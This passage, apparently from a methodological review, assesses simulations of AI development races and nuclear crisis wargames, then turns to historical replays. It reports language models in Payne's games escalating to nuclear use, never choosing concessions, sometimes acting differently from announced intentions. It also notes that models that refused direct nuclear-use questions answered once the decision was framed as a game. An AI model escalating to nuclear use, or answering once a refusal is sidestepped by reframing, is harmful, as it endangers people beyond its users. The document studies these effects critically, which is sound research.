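Pham and colleagues calculate from the same data that human winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This gap is not evidence against the test claim, because the rules guarantee that an outright winner has played Unsafe more often than the loser. If two people chose their moves by coin toss for nine rounds, the gap would average about 20 points. The 16-point gap therefore doesn't show how people react to being ahead or behind.

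### The evolutionary model and its fit

Fernández Domingos and Han's model keeps the three strategies of the earlier evolutionary model, under the names Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe. It adds Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which also copies the rival's previous move but begins with Unsafe. A player who earns *f*₁ copies one who earns *f*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁)))

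The parameter *β* is the strength of selection, or how much success matters when players decide whom to copy. The parameter *µ* is the probability that a player picks a strategy at random.

The researchers' reference setting has a *β* of 2 and a *µ* of 0.02. With these values, a player almost always copies someone who earns 10 units more. The setting favours Always Unsafe when the cap is 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe when it is 60% and Conditionally Safe when it is 90%. The table below lists the resulting rates of Unsafe play, as given by Pham and colleagues, beside three simple predictions. The last column gives the Brier score for predicting a single choice, with each participant counted equally. Lower scores are better.

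| Prediction | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, reference setting | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% | 0.452 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Average of all participants | 58.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 0.243 |
| Each group's own average | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 0.242 |

The model predicts much worse than a coin toss. Of its predictions, participants most clearly contradicted the most distinctive one, that Unsafe play would collapse between caps of 60% and 90%.

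Evolutionary models have failed to reproduce human behaviour in this way before. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* compared people with simulated players in a Prisoner's Dilemma on a 13 × 13 grid. The simulated players copied their most successful neighbour, and their cooperation ended at either zero or close to 100%, never at the level seen among people.

Fernández Domingos and Han brought the model's results much closer to their participants' behaviour by raising *µ* to 0.05 and lowering *β* to 0.01. With these values, a player copies someone who earns 10 units more with a probability of 52.5%, barely above the 50% when the two earn the same. The model then reproduces the broad pattern, in which Unsafe play is highest with the 10% cap and differs little between the other two.

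That agreement is weak evidence for the model. If earnings had no influence, the four strategies would be equally common on average and the model would give 50% Unsafe play at every cap, because each strategy has a mirror image with Safe and Unsafe exchanged. Weakening selection therefore moves the predictions from the extremes towards 50%. The human rates lie between 56% and 64%, so some setting was likely to come close to them.

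The researchers also chose the strategies after seeing the data. They included the two conditional strategies because the regressions had shown that people respond to their rival, and distinguished between them because first moves seemed to matter. They then selected *β* to match the three groups, so the result is a calibration rather than an out-of-sample test. One prediction could have failed, because the revised model predicted a clearer difference with a low cap before the 10% group had played. The raw averages matched that prediction, but almost any theory in which people dislike losing money also predicts more Unsafe play when the danger is smaller.

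Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, list three things readers need to know before counting a fit in a theory's favour: which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, and how likely other results were. The evolutionary model does poorly on the first, since changing two parameters takes it from almost always playing Unsafe to playing Unsafe about half the time.

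A measure called completeness shows how little the three group averages can test. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) defines it as

(error of a naive prediction − error of the model) / (error of the naive prediction − lowest achievable error)

If the naive prediction is the average of all participants and the model may use only the cap, the naive error is 0.243 and the lowest achievable error is 0.242. A model that matched all three averages exactly would have a completeness of 100%, even though it reduced the error by about half a percent. Nearly all the variation is between people and between rounds, which the averages leave out.

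Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, proposes a stricter comparison. The researcher takes a theory's parameters from earlier literature, fits none of them to the data under test, and measures how much of the theory's completeness, a measure of predictive power, remains. For choices between lotteries, prospect theory (a model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities) kept two thirds of its completeness, while a rival theory, disappointment aversion, kept none. The race model's reference setting was roughly such a test, since it used standard values, and it failed. The fitted version could still gain support if the researchers kept its parameters fixed and accurately predicted play with a new cap or a different speed advantage.

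Even if the model predicted average behaviour correctly, this would not show that participants chose their strategies by the process it assumes. In the model, players compare strategies across a population and copy the successful ones. Participants could not do this, because each played one race and saw only one rival's results. Data can also resemble imitation when people are not imitating. In another experiment, reported in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments Does Not Promote Cooperation in Social Networks*, about 75% of moves matched those of the most successful neighbour. But defection was almost always the most successful move, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating.

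### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues checked their simulation at four levels before interpreting it. The first, which they call mechanical validity, is verification. A program, not the language model, calculates progress, payoffs and setbacks, so a model's arithmetic mistakes can affect its choices but not the score. The researchers also repeated the regression on the human data and came within 0.002 of the published coefficients.

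Task validity, the second level, is whether the player can follow the game. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with these results:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the result at the end of a race | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
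| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A model that can't identify who is ahead can't respond sensibly to falling behind, even if it can state the rules perfectly. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not among the seven models the researchers compared with people. Those seven may well have tracked the race better, but the audit doesn't show that. The human participants, by contrast, all had to pass a comprehension test before playing.

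To test the third level, representation robustness, the researchers changed how the game was presented but not its rules. They described it through different stories and replaced Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories produced different play from a neutral description when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe, although the choice of letter should not matter to a player who understands the game. The largest difference over full races was 34 percentage points.

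Pham and colleagues treat this result cautiously because they alternated the letters between repetitions instead of testing every combination. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5% of the time, which is a reason not to interpret its moves as strategy. The same check is needed when language models play leaders in military crises, where neutral wording is harder to find.

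The researchers compare the models' play with people's only at the fourth level. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was closest to people, at 54%.

GPT-5.4-nano's sequences of moves were quite different from people's. The researchers found eleven common patterns in all the players' opening moves and positions, and each pattern included some people. But 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the patterns, compared with 13% of all sequences. The researchers also trained a statistical model on each group's decisions to see which facts best predicted an Unsafe move. For people, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight and the gap in progress carried 14%. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 7% and 33%.

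Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 shows the reverse. The rival's last move carried 51% of the weight in its choices, close to the human figure, but it chose Unsafe only 22% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano therefore matches people best on average choices, and Claude Sonnet 5 on responses to the rival. These weights are rough, because the statistical model predicted human choices only slightly better than chance (a balanced accuracy of 0.54, where 0.50 is guessing). The language models also played against copies of themselves, so they faced different histories than people did. Giving each language model the recorded human histories and asking for the next move would be a fairer comparison.

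A researcher could also often match the human average just by choosing how to describe a company's executive. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The language-model races also show that a player's position can be misleading. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33.1% of the time when it was last and 19.7% when it was leading or tied for the lead, as the test claim predicts. With the boldest descriptions of the executive, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50.2%) than when leading (63.2%). Pham and colleagues think the likely reason is selection, since frequent Unsafe moves put a player in the lead. The human regressions have the same problem, but there the researchers cannot see each player's inclinations as clearly.

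### Whether the participants can stand in for company leaders

People playing for a £2 prize are not running AI companies, but some evidence suggests that this difference matters less than one might think. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons from studies that ran the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary people, and found that the two groups responded differently in only 19 of them.

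But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, noticed that few of the experiments had affected anyone. If an experiment affects neither elites nor ordinary people, the two groups will look alike. After removing unsuitable comparisons and pooling similar ones, they found 28 with a significant effect on ordinary people, and elites responded differently in 12 of those (43%). That share probably overstates the true difference, because selecting significant effects tends to select exaggerated ones. Even so, the original 12% is weak grounds for assuming that leaders would play the race game as the participants did.

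There is direct evidence that responses to falling behind depend on the kind of participant. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. In the task, as described in an early version of the study (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2016), participants in groups of six divided their money between a safe and a risky asset over eight periods, and some groups saw a ranking after each period. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they saw a ranking, even if it had no effect on their pay. Students responded to rankings only when money depended on rank.

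The race game has a money prize, so it resembles the condition in which both groups responded. But if company leaders care about rank for its own sake, as the professionals seem to, a game with ordinary participants would understate how leaders react to falling behind. Leaders also answer to boards and regulators and have far more to lose than the players, which could weaken their reaction. In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could harm people outside the company. Because of these differences, we can't infer from the experiment how often developers would cut corners.

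The experiment can still count against a theory. The evolutionary model at its reference setting makes a specific prediction about play under known rules, and people who had passed a test on those rules did not play that way. Anyone who applies the prediction to companies, whose payoffs nobody knows, needs a reason to think it would work better there. The experiment also shows that frequent Unsafe play doesn't require unusually bold people, since players' taste for risk predicted so little about how they played.

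A modest change to the design would properly test whether being behind makes players choose Unsafe more often. Researchers could start some players, chosen at random, one step behind and pair everyone with a computer-controlled rival that followed a fixed sequence of moves. Position would then not depend on a player's own habits, and the rival would behave the same way whether a player was behind or level. If the true effect is as large as the most favourable regression estimate, being a step behind would raise Unsafe play from 50% to about 57%. Detecting that reliably from one decision per person would take roughly 750 players in each group, more than twice as many as finished the whole original experiment. Estimating the size of the effect in companies would still require field evidence, such as records of firms that rushed a product to market.

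## Checking whether simulated escalation comes from the rules of the game

People might have played the race game differently if losers could also suffer a setback. The crisis games that researchers run with language models have many more rules, so when a simulated leader launches a nuclear weapon, the cause could be the model or the game's rules.

Researchers can use sensitivity testing to check whether simulated escalation comes from the rules of the game. They keep the players fixed, change one feature of the game, and see whether the outcome changes. If the same models used nuclear weapons in nine games out of ten with a deadline and in one out of ten without it, reporting only that they tend to start nuclear wars would be misleading.

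### Which features to change, and how many runs it takes

The objective is an obvious feature to vary, since a player who has to win a dispute will reject compromises that a player who only has to survive it would accept. The action menu matters too, because it includes moves players might not have thought of and leaves out others. A deadline creates a last turn, when a losing player has nothing more to lose and the rival can't retaliate. The adjudicator is the person, formula or language model that decides what each move achieves. If it lets every threat succeed, players will learn to make threats.

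Wording can change a model's choices, as relabelling the moves did in the race game, and can even affect whether a model answers at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine in the study answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The study is also a good example of changing one feature. The researchers wrote nine rounds of escalating history in advance, let the model choose only the tenth move, and varied only the language of the prompt. Any difference in that move must come from the language, since the model had made no earlier choices. However, a fixed history can't show how a small early difference grows over nine rounds.

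*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. It also repeats each question with the answers in random order to guard against a model's bias toward certain positions, such as the first.

How many runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of games that escalate in the two versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs roughly this many runs of each version:

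*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If half the games escalate in the original version, detecting a rise to 80% in the altered version takes about 36 runs of each version, a rise to 70% about 90, and a rise to 60% about 385. Three runs of each are too few to detect a difference of any size. Even if all three games escalated in one version and none in the other, chance alone would produce a split that extreme one time in ten, given three escalations in six games.

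Running a simulation more times doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher weighing a steak a hundred times with a thumb on the scale, which gives a precise figure that is still wrong.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

The best-known recent result comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs, each leading an invented nuclear power. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. In every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose their actions at the same time.

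The actions form an escalation ladder of 30 options. Each has a numerical value, but the models saw only the descriptions. The values run from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, which means an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Returning to the starting positions has a value of 0, and a limited nuclear strike has a value of 450. Once a player chose an action at 125 or above, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push the action up by one to three rungs, and the rival could not tell that it was an accident.

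The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level. (A game against itself counts as two.)

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

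Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. At least one side reached the level of tactical use in 95% of games and the level of strategic threats in 76%. The two identical figures have caused some confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the 95% figure to threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne on the use of battlefield weapons.

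Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents raised its choices of 725 and 950.

The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high. A threat to destroy cities has a value of 850, so counting every game that reached 450 or above includes any game in which a player made that threat but nobody used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a strategic threat came before any nuclear use. If these were in three separate games and no nuclear use followed, the true rate would be 17 games out of 21, or 81%, which is still very high.

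### How the rules reward escalation

Payne's scoring gives players a strong reason to escalate. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright. A player who makes a concession while the rival attacks therefore loses more ground than one who neither concedes nor escalates. The main penalty for nuclear use is military. If both sides use tactical weapons, each loses about 23% of its conventional forces per turn. The scoring doesn't count civilian deaths, and two players can't both do well by settling.

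In Payne's simulations, no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder. He suggests that training may have made capitulation hard for models, or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the scoring discouraged concessions. The models didn't see the numbers, but they could watch the territorial balance move, and several scenarios warned them that backing down would lose them allies or invite new challenges. Someone could test this explanation by awarding both sides points for a settlement and running the same models again. Payne has published his code, which makes this easier.

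The rules also explain why every game had a winner. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes another researcher's AI crisis simulations, which most often ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Nuclear use was usually limited, and decisive victories were rare.

Deadlines seem to have had the largest effect. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory would win, although half of these games ended in a knockout well before then. GPT-5.2's median peak on the ladder was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If the appearances were independent, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

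The games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, players read that the enemy was about to launch and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, they read that their regime faced destruction and that all options must be considered. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, though he thinks the consistency of each model's behaviour suggests that the deadline was the cause. His strongest evidence is probably the scenario about mining rights, whose text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 played it twice, reached between 450 and 725, and won both times. But this scenario also differed from the open-ended ones in its subject and its winner-takes-all prize. A proper test would run it with and without the deadline and change nothing else.

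The rules can't fully explain the escalation, because different models played the same scenario very differently. In a crisis about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini reached 850 on the escalation ladder and finished in 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for all 40 turns without either side going beyond 125. These are single games, but they show that the rules don't force every player to escalate.

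Payne's games also bear on the claim that competitors who fall behind take more risks. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually kept losing ground without resorting to nuclear weapons, but it gambled when there was a deadline. By turn 11 of one 12-turn game, Claude had 3.98 of the 5 points it needed, but GPT-5.2 then threatened its cities and won by a knockout. Being behind therefore seems to have led to risk-taking mainly when time was running out, and in a game where a last-minute threat could reverse an almost complete defeat. Many AI-race models also reward only the winner, so their designers should check whether trailing players still take risks when second place is worth something. The race game at least hid which round would be the last.

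### A changed objective and a rival explanation

League and Dawson, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, expected the same escalation in their own game. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of picking them from a list. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

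League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives in a game rather than the disposition of the models, but they acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in at least two ways, the free choice of goals and of moves, so they don't know which mattered. If the new weapons stayed in the third version, the objective may have had its effect only in combination with them.

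Some of what Payne's models wrote fits that suggestion. In one game, Claude justified a strategic nuclear threat by citing its instructions, specifically its role as the aggressor and the scenario's warning that "this opportunity may not come again". However, a model's stated reasons aren't always what produced its choice.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) traces the escalation to training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in training data. A model may therefore have learned from texts in which leaders sound more willing to fight than they are. Jacquelyn Schneider's team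 at Stanford suspects the same cause after running its own wargames with language models, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

Panda and Reddie call this a plausible explanation but admit that nobody can reason with much certainty about how models weigh what they have read. On its own, it doesn't easily explain League and Dawson's first two versions, in which models with the same training found ways out. But the two explanations are compatible. An instruction to win could lead a model to draw on the literature on coercion, in which case the objective would trigger the escalation and the training would determine its form.

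### An experiment that could separate them

League and Dawson propose using a single model version and a single scenario, and varying the goals and the type of move in a few hundred runs. This gives four combinations, and the existing studies cover only some of them:

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets the goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Free moves** | League and Dawson's first two versions | League and Dawson's third version |
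| **Menu of moves** | Neither study | Closest to Payne's games |

Payne's game used a formula to decide what each move on the menu achieved, but in a game with free moves, someone would have to decide this. Replacing the menu with free moves would therefore change the adjudicator too. To keep the scoring consistent, a separate judge who doesn't know the players' goals could place each free move on the escalation ladder, and the same formula could then score all the games.

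It would also help to give some players an explicit but peaceful objective, such as bringing the dispute to arbitration within the same number of turns. If these players escalated too, the problem would be having any fixed goal. Otherwise, the escalation would come from the particular goal the other players were given.

None of this varies the training data. To do that, researchers could make three copies of a model whose weights they can modify, then train one further on histories of restraint and war termination, one on an equal amount of coercive strategy, and one on unrelated text. Each copy would then play all four versions. If training matters, the copies should escalate to different degrees even under identical goals. If the objective matters, setting it should raise escalation in all three. A large increase in the copy trained on coercion and a small one in the copy trained on restraint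 would support the combined explanation. Finding no difference between the copies would be weaker evidence, since a little extra training may not undo what a model learned from a far larger body of text.

With 100 runs of each of the four versions, comparing all the games with set goals to all those without could detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. The menu would have to change the effect of the goals by about 28 points for that change to be detectable. Three copies would require 1,200 runs in total, which is far too many for human players but feasible for language models.

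### Comparing models with people in crisis games

Varying the rules can show what changes a model's behaviour, but not whether people would have behaved the same way. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), an early comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, put national security experts and language models through the same kind of fictional crisis between the United States and China, in separate simulations. An early version of the paper describes 107 experts. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and didn't respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. The models tested are now several generations old.

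A newer comparison found less aggression but, again, little agreement. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used four training simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire, that groups of students on American MBA programmes had already played. Six models received the same background reading and menus as the students. For each country or organisation, a player made one economic, one security and one political choice, each from three to six options. All the simulations except the wildfire one had a second round.

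| Model | Same choice as students, round 1 | Same choice as students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 33% |
| Claude | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen | 32% | 27% |
| Grok | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time. Four of the models did clearly better than this in the first round, but none did in the second. The second round had only 45 decisions, so each model's match rate in that round is uncertain by more than ten percentage points in either direction.

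The researchers matched the reading and the options but not how the decisions were made. The students worked in groups and discussed the results of the first round before the second. There also seems to have been about one student answer per choice, since 22 roles with three choices each would give 66 decisions and the first round has 63. Without a second group of students in each role, nobody knows how often people would agree with each other. If they would agree about half the time, 54% is as close as a model could be expected to get.

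Solopova and colleagues also rated how severe each action was. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The researchers interpret this as a response to the unfolding crisis, but the instructors wrote the options, and offering more severe options in the second round would have had the same effect. Comparing each choice with the average severity of the options on offer would help distinguish the two explanations.

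GPT-5.2 was tested in both this study and Payne's. In this study, the severity of its choices stayed comparatively stable between rounds, and like the other models it mostly justified them in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk. In Payne's games with deadlines, it reached the level of nuclear use every time. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but their results make it hard to describe GPT-5.2 as hawkish or dovish without specifying the game.

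Some critics doubt that better matching would make models useful substitutes for people. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, points out that human players forget things, dislike the facilitator and prefer some players to others, and argues that such quirks help wargames resemble real decisions. Panda and Reddie go further. They regard wargames as a method for studying human judgement, and call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames. They think such games provide data about language models but very little about wars between humans.

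### Informing decisions or stress-testing agents

That objection is much weaker if the simulation is meant to study the language model itself. League and Dawson expect future decisions to come from teams of people and AI systems, so they want to know how the AI part behaves under pressure. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame involving language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to outside inspection, that the system is safe enough for that use. He thinks the proper role of open-ended games today is to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions.

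Matlin is especially concerned about games in which a language model both plays and adjudicates, because its output determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. An adjudicating model could escalate the conflict through its rulings even if every player acted with restraint. He also warns of "decision laundering", in which a choice gains unearned authority by passing through a game.

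League and Dawson would judge AI players against human players instead of against perfection, and human wargames also have serious flaws, including few runs and a bias towards action. This is a fair defence of using models in research, but a weaker defence of using their games to set policy, because the low standard of many human games is a reason to be cautious about human games too.

Stress-testing requires much less realism than prediction. A single game in which an agent launches a nuclear strike shows that the agent can do so under those conditions, however artificial they are, and gives its developers something to investigate. Restraint in one set of games is much less informative. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have seen it reach the level of nuclear use in one of its six games and might have concluded that it was a cautious adviser.

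## Replaying historical crises

In a historical replay, the researcher starts a simulation from the conditions of a past crisis and compares the simulated events with what happened. This comparison isn't possible for Payne's nuclear powers or for Red and Blue in League and Dawson's game, because they are fictional and no record shows what their governments would have done.

### How a replay works

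The starting date determines how much of a crisis the simulation has to reproduce. A replay of the outbreak of the First World War could begin on 28 June 1914, with the assassination of the heir to the Austrian throne. It could also begin on 28 July, when Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, but then it would only have to reproduce the spread of a war that had already begun.

Next, the researcher reconstructs what each government knew on that date, which is less than historians know now. If a briefing describes Germany as bent on expansion, the French players start with a conclusion that French ministers had to draw from ambiguous evidence. The researcher then disguises the names, so that players can't follow the history they remember, and runs the simulation several times.

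The comparison can cover events, such as declarations of war, and perceptions, such as how hostile each side thinks the others are. It can also cover the order of events. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it, and ordered it again the next day. Germany demanded on 31 July that Russia stop, and declared war on 1 August. If Germany mobilised first in the simulation and Russia responded, the simulation would produce the same war for a different reason.

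### Students in the roles of 1914

*An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes an early and unusually careful replay, run at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961. The replay used the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game developed by the political scientist Harold Guetzkow and his colleagues, in which people make each country's decisions and formulas calculate many of the economic and political consequences.

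Students played the leaders of five countries. They received an international history, statements of their country's policies, a sketch of their character's personality and disguised versions of real diplomatic messages from 1914. The researchers took the events from a day-by-day chronology compiled at Stanford.

The researchers chose the characters partly for their influence and partly for how much material about them survived. France's president, its premier and the political director of its foreign ministry were all away on a mission to Russia that July, and the acting foreign minister was a novice, so they chose Philippe Berthelot, the official he relied on. For Austria-Hungary, they passed over Emperor Franz Joseph, who was old and recovering from an illness, and chose the foreign minister, Berchtold, and the army's chief of staff, Conrad. Conrad was the best documented of its key figures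 after the emperor. But he had been urging war with Serbia for years, so choosing him may have made the simulated Austria-Hungary more warlike.

Hermann and Hermann matched students to characters by scoring texts for signs of each leader's personality and using standard tests such as the California Psychological Inventory. They called the resulting traits tentative because they had a small sample of texts for each leader and hadn't checked whether a second reader would score the texts the same way.

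They were more careful with the students' messages, which coders scored for hostility and for statements about capability. Agreement between coders was 0.82 for hostility and 0.83 for capability, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers could then compare these scores with similar ones for the real documents of 1914. Such comparisons are sensitive to the choice of countries. In the historical data, a relationship that was significant for the five countries in the game was no longer significant when the researchers added Serbia, which was at the centre of the crisis.

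The researchers also tried to find out whether the players had recognised 1914. In a questionnaire, they listed several historical situations and asked how closely each resembled the game. Most players ticked more than one, so it is unclear whether the game reminded them more of 1914 than of, say, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. The researchers didn't ask when players had noticed a resemblance. Near the end of one run, a messenger seems to have suggested the parallel to several players. Six of the nine messengers, who saw traffic between all the countries, reported a similarity to the First World War. Hermann and Hermann concluded that an open question without a list would have been better.

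They doubted whether to publish so small a pilot, and published it partly because other writers were already discussing it. They warned that they were mainly examining a way to evaluate simulations, and that two runs could only illustrate what a larger programme might do. Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, raised a more basic objection by asking what would follow if the chain of events that led to the war had a true probability of only 0.3. A simulation that reproduced it every time would then be wrong, and a perfect one would still have a 49% chance of not reproducing it in two runs.

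### Testing relationships instead of events

Researchers can avoid relying on a single chain of events by checking whether the same general relationships hold in the simulation and in the world. For example, governments may perceive more threat from a rival alliance than from their own allies, and governments that perceive more hostility may also express more of it.

*A Comparison of Hostile Behavior of Decision-Makers in Simulate and Historical Data* (Zinnes, 1966) tested hypotheses of this kind on documents from 1914 and on earlier runs of the Inter-Nation Simulation. Those runs were about the spread of nuclear weapons and were not modelled on 1914, so the agreement between the simulation and the historical data cannot be explained by players recognising the July crisis.

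Whether the two sets of data agreed depended heavily on how she measured hostility. For the simulation, she used a psychological index built from three themes in the players' messages. Nobody had coded the 1914 documents for everything the index needed, so she used a different measure for them. In almost every case where the index supported a hypothesis in the simulation, the 1914 data supported it too. But when she replaced the index with simple counts of the same three themes, the support in the simulation mostly disappeared. The counts also had small negative correlations with the index, which she could not explain.

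Zinnes counted two results as agreeing if both were statistically significant, whatever their size, so a weak relationship in the game could count as matching a strong one in 1914. The hypotheses also overlapped. As a colleague pointed out, if threat and hostility both occur mainly between rival alliances, the two will be correlated anyway, so counting each supported hypothesis as a separate success exaggerates the evidence.

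Nardin and Cutler (1969), in *Reliability and Validity of Some Patterns of International Interaction in an Inter-Nation Simulation*, compared the sizes of 21 correlations in two series of runs. Only two differed by 0.20 or more. When they compared the combined runs with the real international system, ten of the 21 differed by that much. The simulation therefore gave similar results in both series, but these often differed from those in the real system.

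All ten of these relationships were strong in the real system and weak in the game. Nardin and Cutler concluded that the game failed to generate them. Another possible explanation is that students in unfamiliar roles behave more erratically than governments. Such random variation would reduce the strongest correlations most in both series of runs.

In *National and International Systems*, Bremer (1970) replaced the human players of the Inter-Nation Simulation with programmed rules and created 24 simulated systems of five nations each. He examined how three national attributes related to fourteen kinds of behaviour. The version without people matched real nations in about two-thirds of the relationships, whereas the original matched them in just under half. Using human players therefore did not guarantee a more realistic simulation.

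Bremer's results also depended on how much real time one simulated period represented. When a period represented a year, the simulated countries changed much faster than Western countries had in recent years. The results fitted better when it represented a decade, which suggested to him that the model suited long-term trends. Such a model is of little use for replaying a five-week crisis.

Matching such relationships may also be too weak a test for policy advice. Thorson argued that most of the validation work on the Inter-Nation Simulation compared only inputs and outputs. He thought a simulation used for policy should probably also go through the same internal changes as the real system. A government that wants to know when to intervene in a crisis needs the simulation to get the intermediate steps right.

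### Role-playing many conflicts

Researchers can also replay many smaller conflicts instead of one famous crisis. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, combined results for eight real disputes. Students role-played the parties, and Green compared their decisions with the real ones. Other students and game theory experts predicted the decisions from the same descriptions, without role-playing. Everyone chose from a list of possible decisions, so Green could calculate how often a random choice would be right.

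| Conflict | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Sports pay dispute | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment decision in a company | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
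| Iraq–Syria water dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than the game theorists, this would happen by chance about four times in a thousand. This is stronger evidence than any single replay because it covers several cases and includes baselines. The game theorists' poor results are a reason not to assume that a formal model of an AI race will predict better than a role-play.

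Only one of the eight conflicts was between states. In 1975, Iraq and Syria massed troops on their border after Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates. Nine of ten role-plays predicted the actual decision, but so did six of eight game theorists. Each forecast also covered only one decision, whereas an AI-race simulation may cover years of decisions that build on each other.

Green disguised the parties and some other details, and left out the answers of anyone who correctly identified the conflict. Nobody identified any of the three conflicts that were new to the 2005 study. This safeguard works because each participant has a separate memory, so the researcher can drop a student who has read about the Euphrates dispute and keep the rest.

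### Language models replay the world wars

Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) gave the roles to language models in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*. They simulated the outbreaks of the two world wars and China's Warring States period, in which seven states fought for supremacy until Qin conquered the other six in 221 BC.

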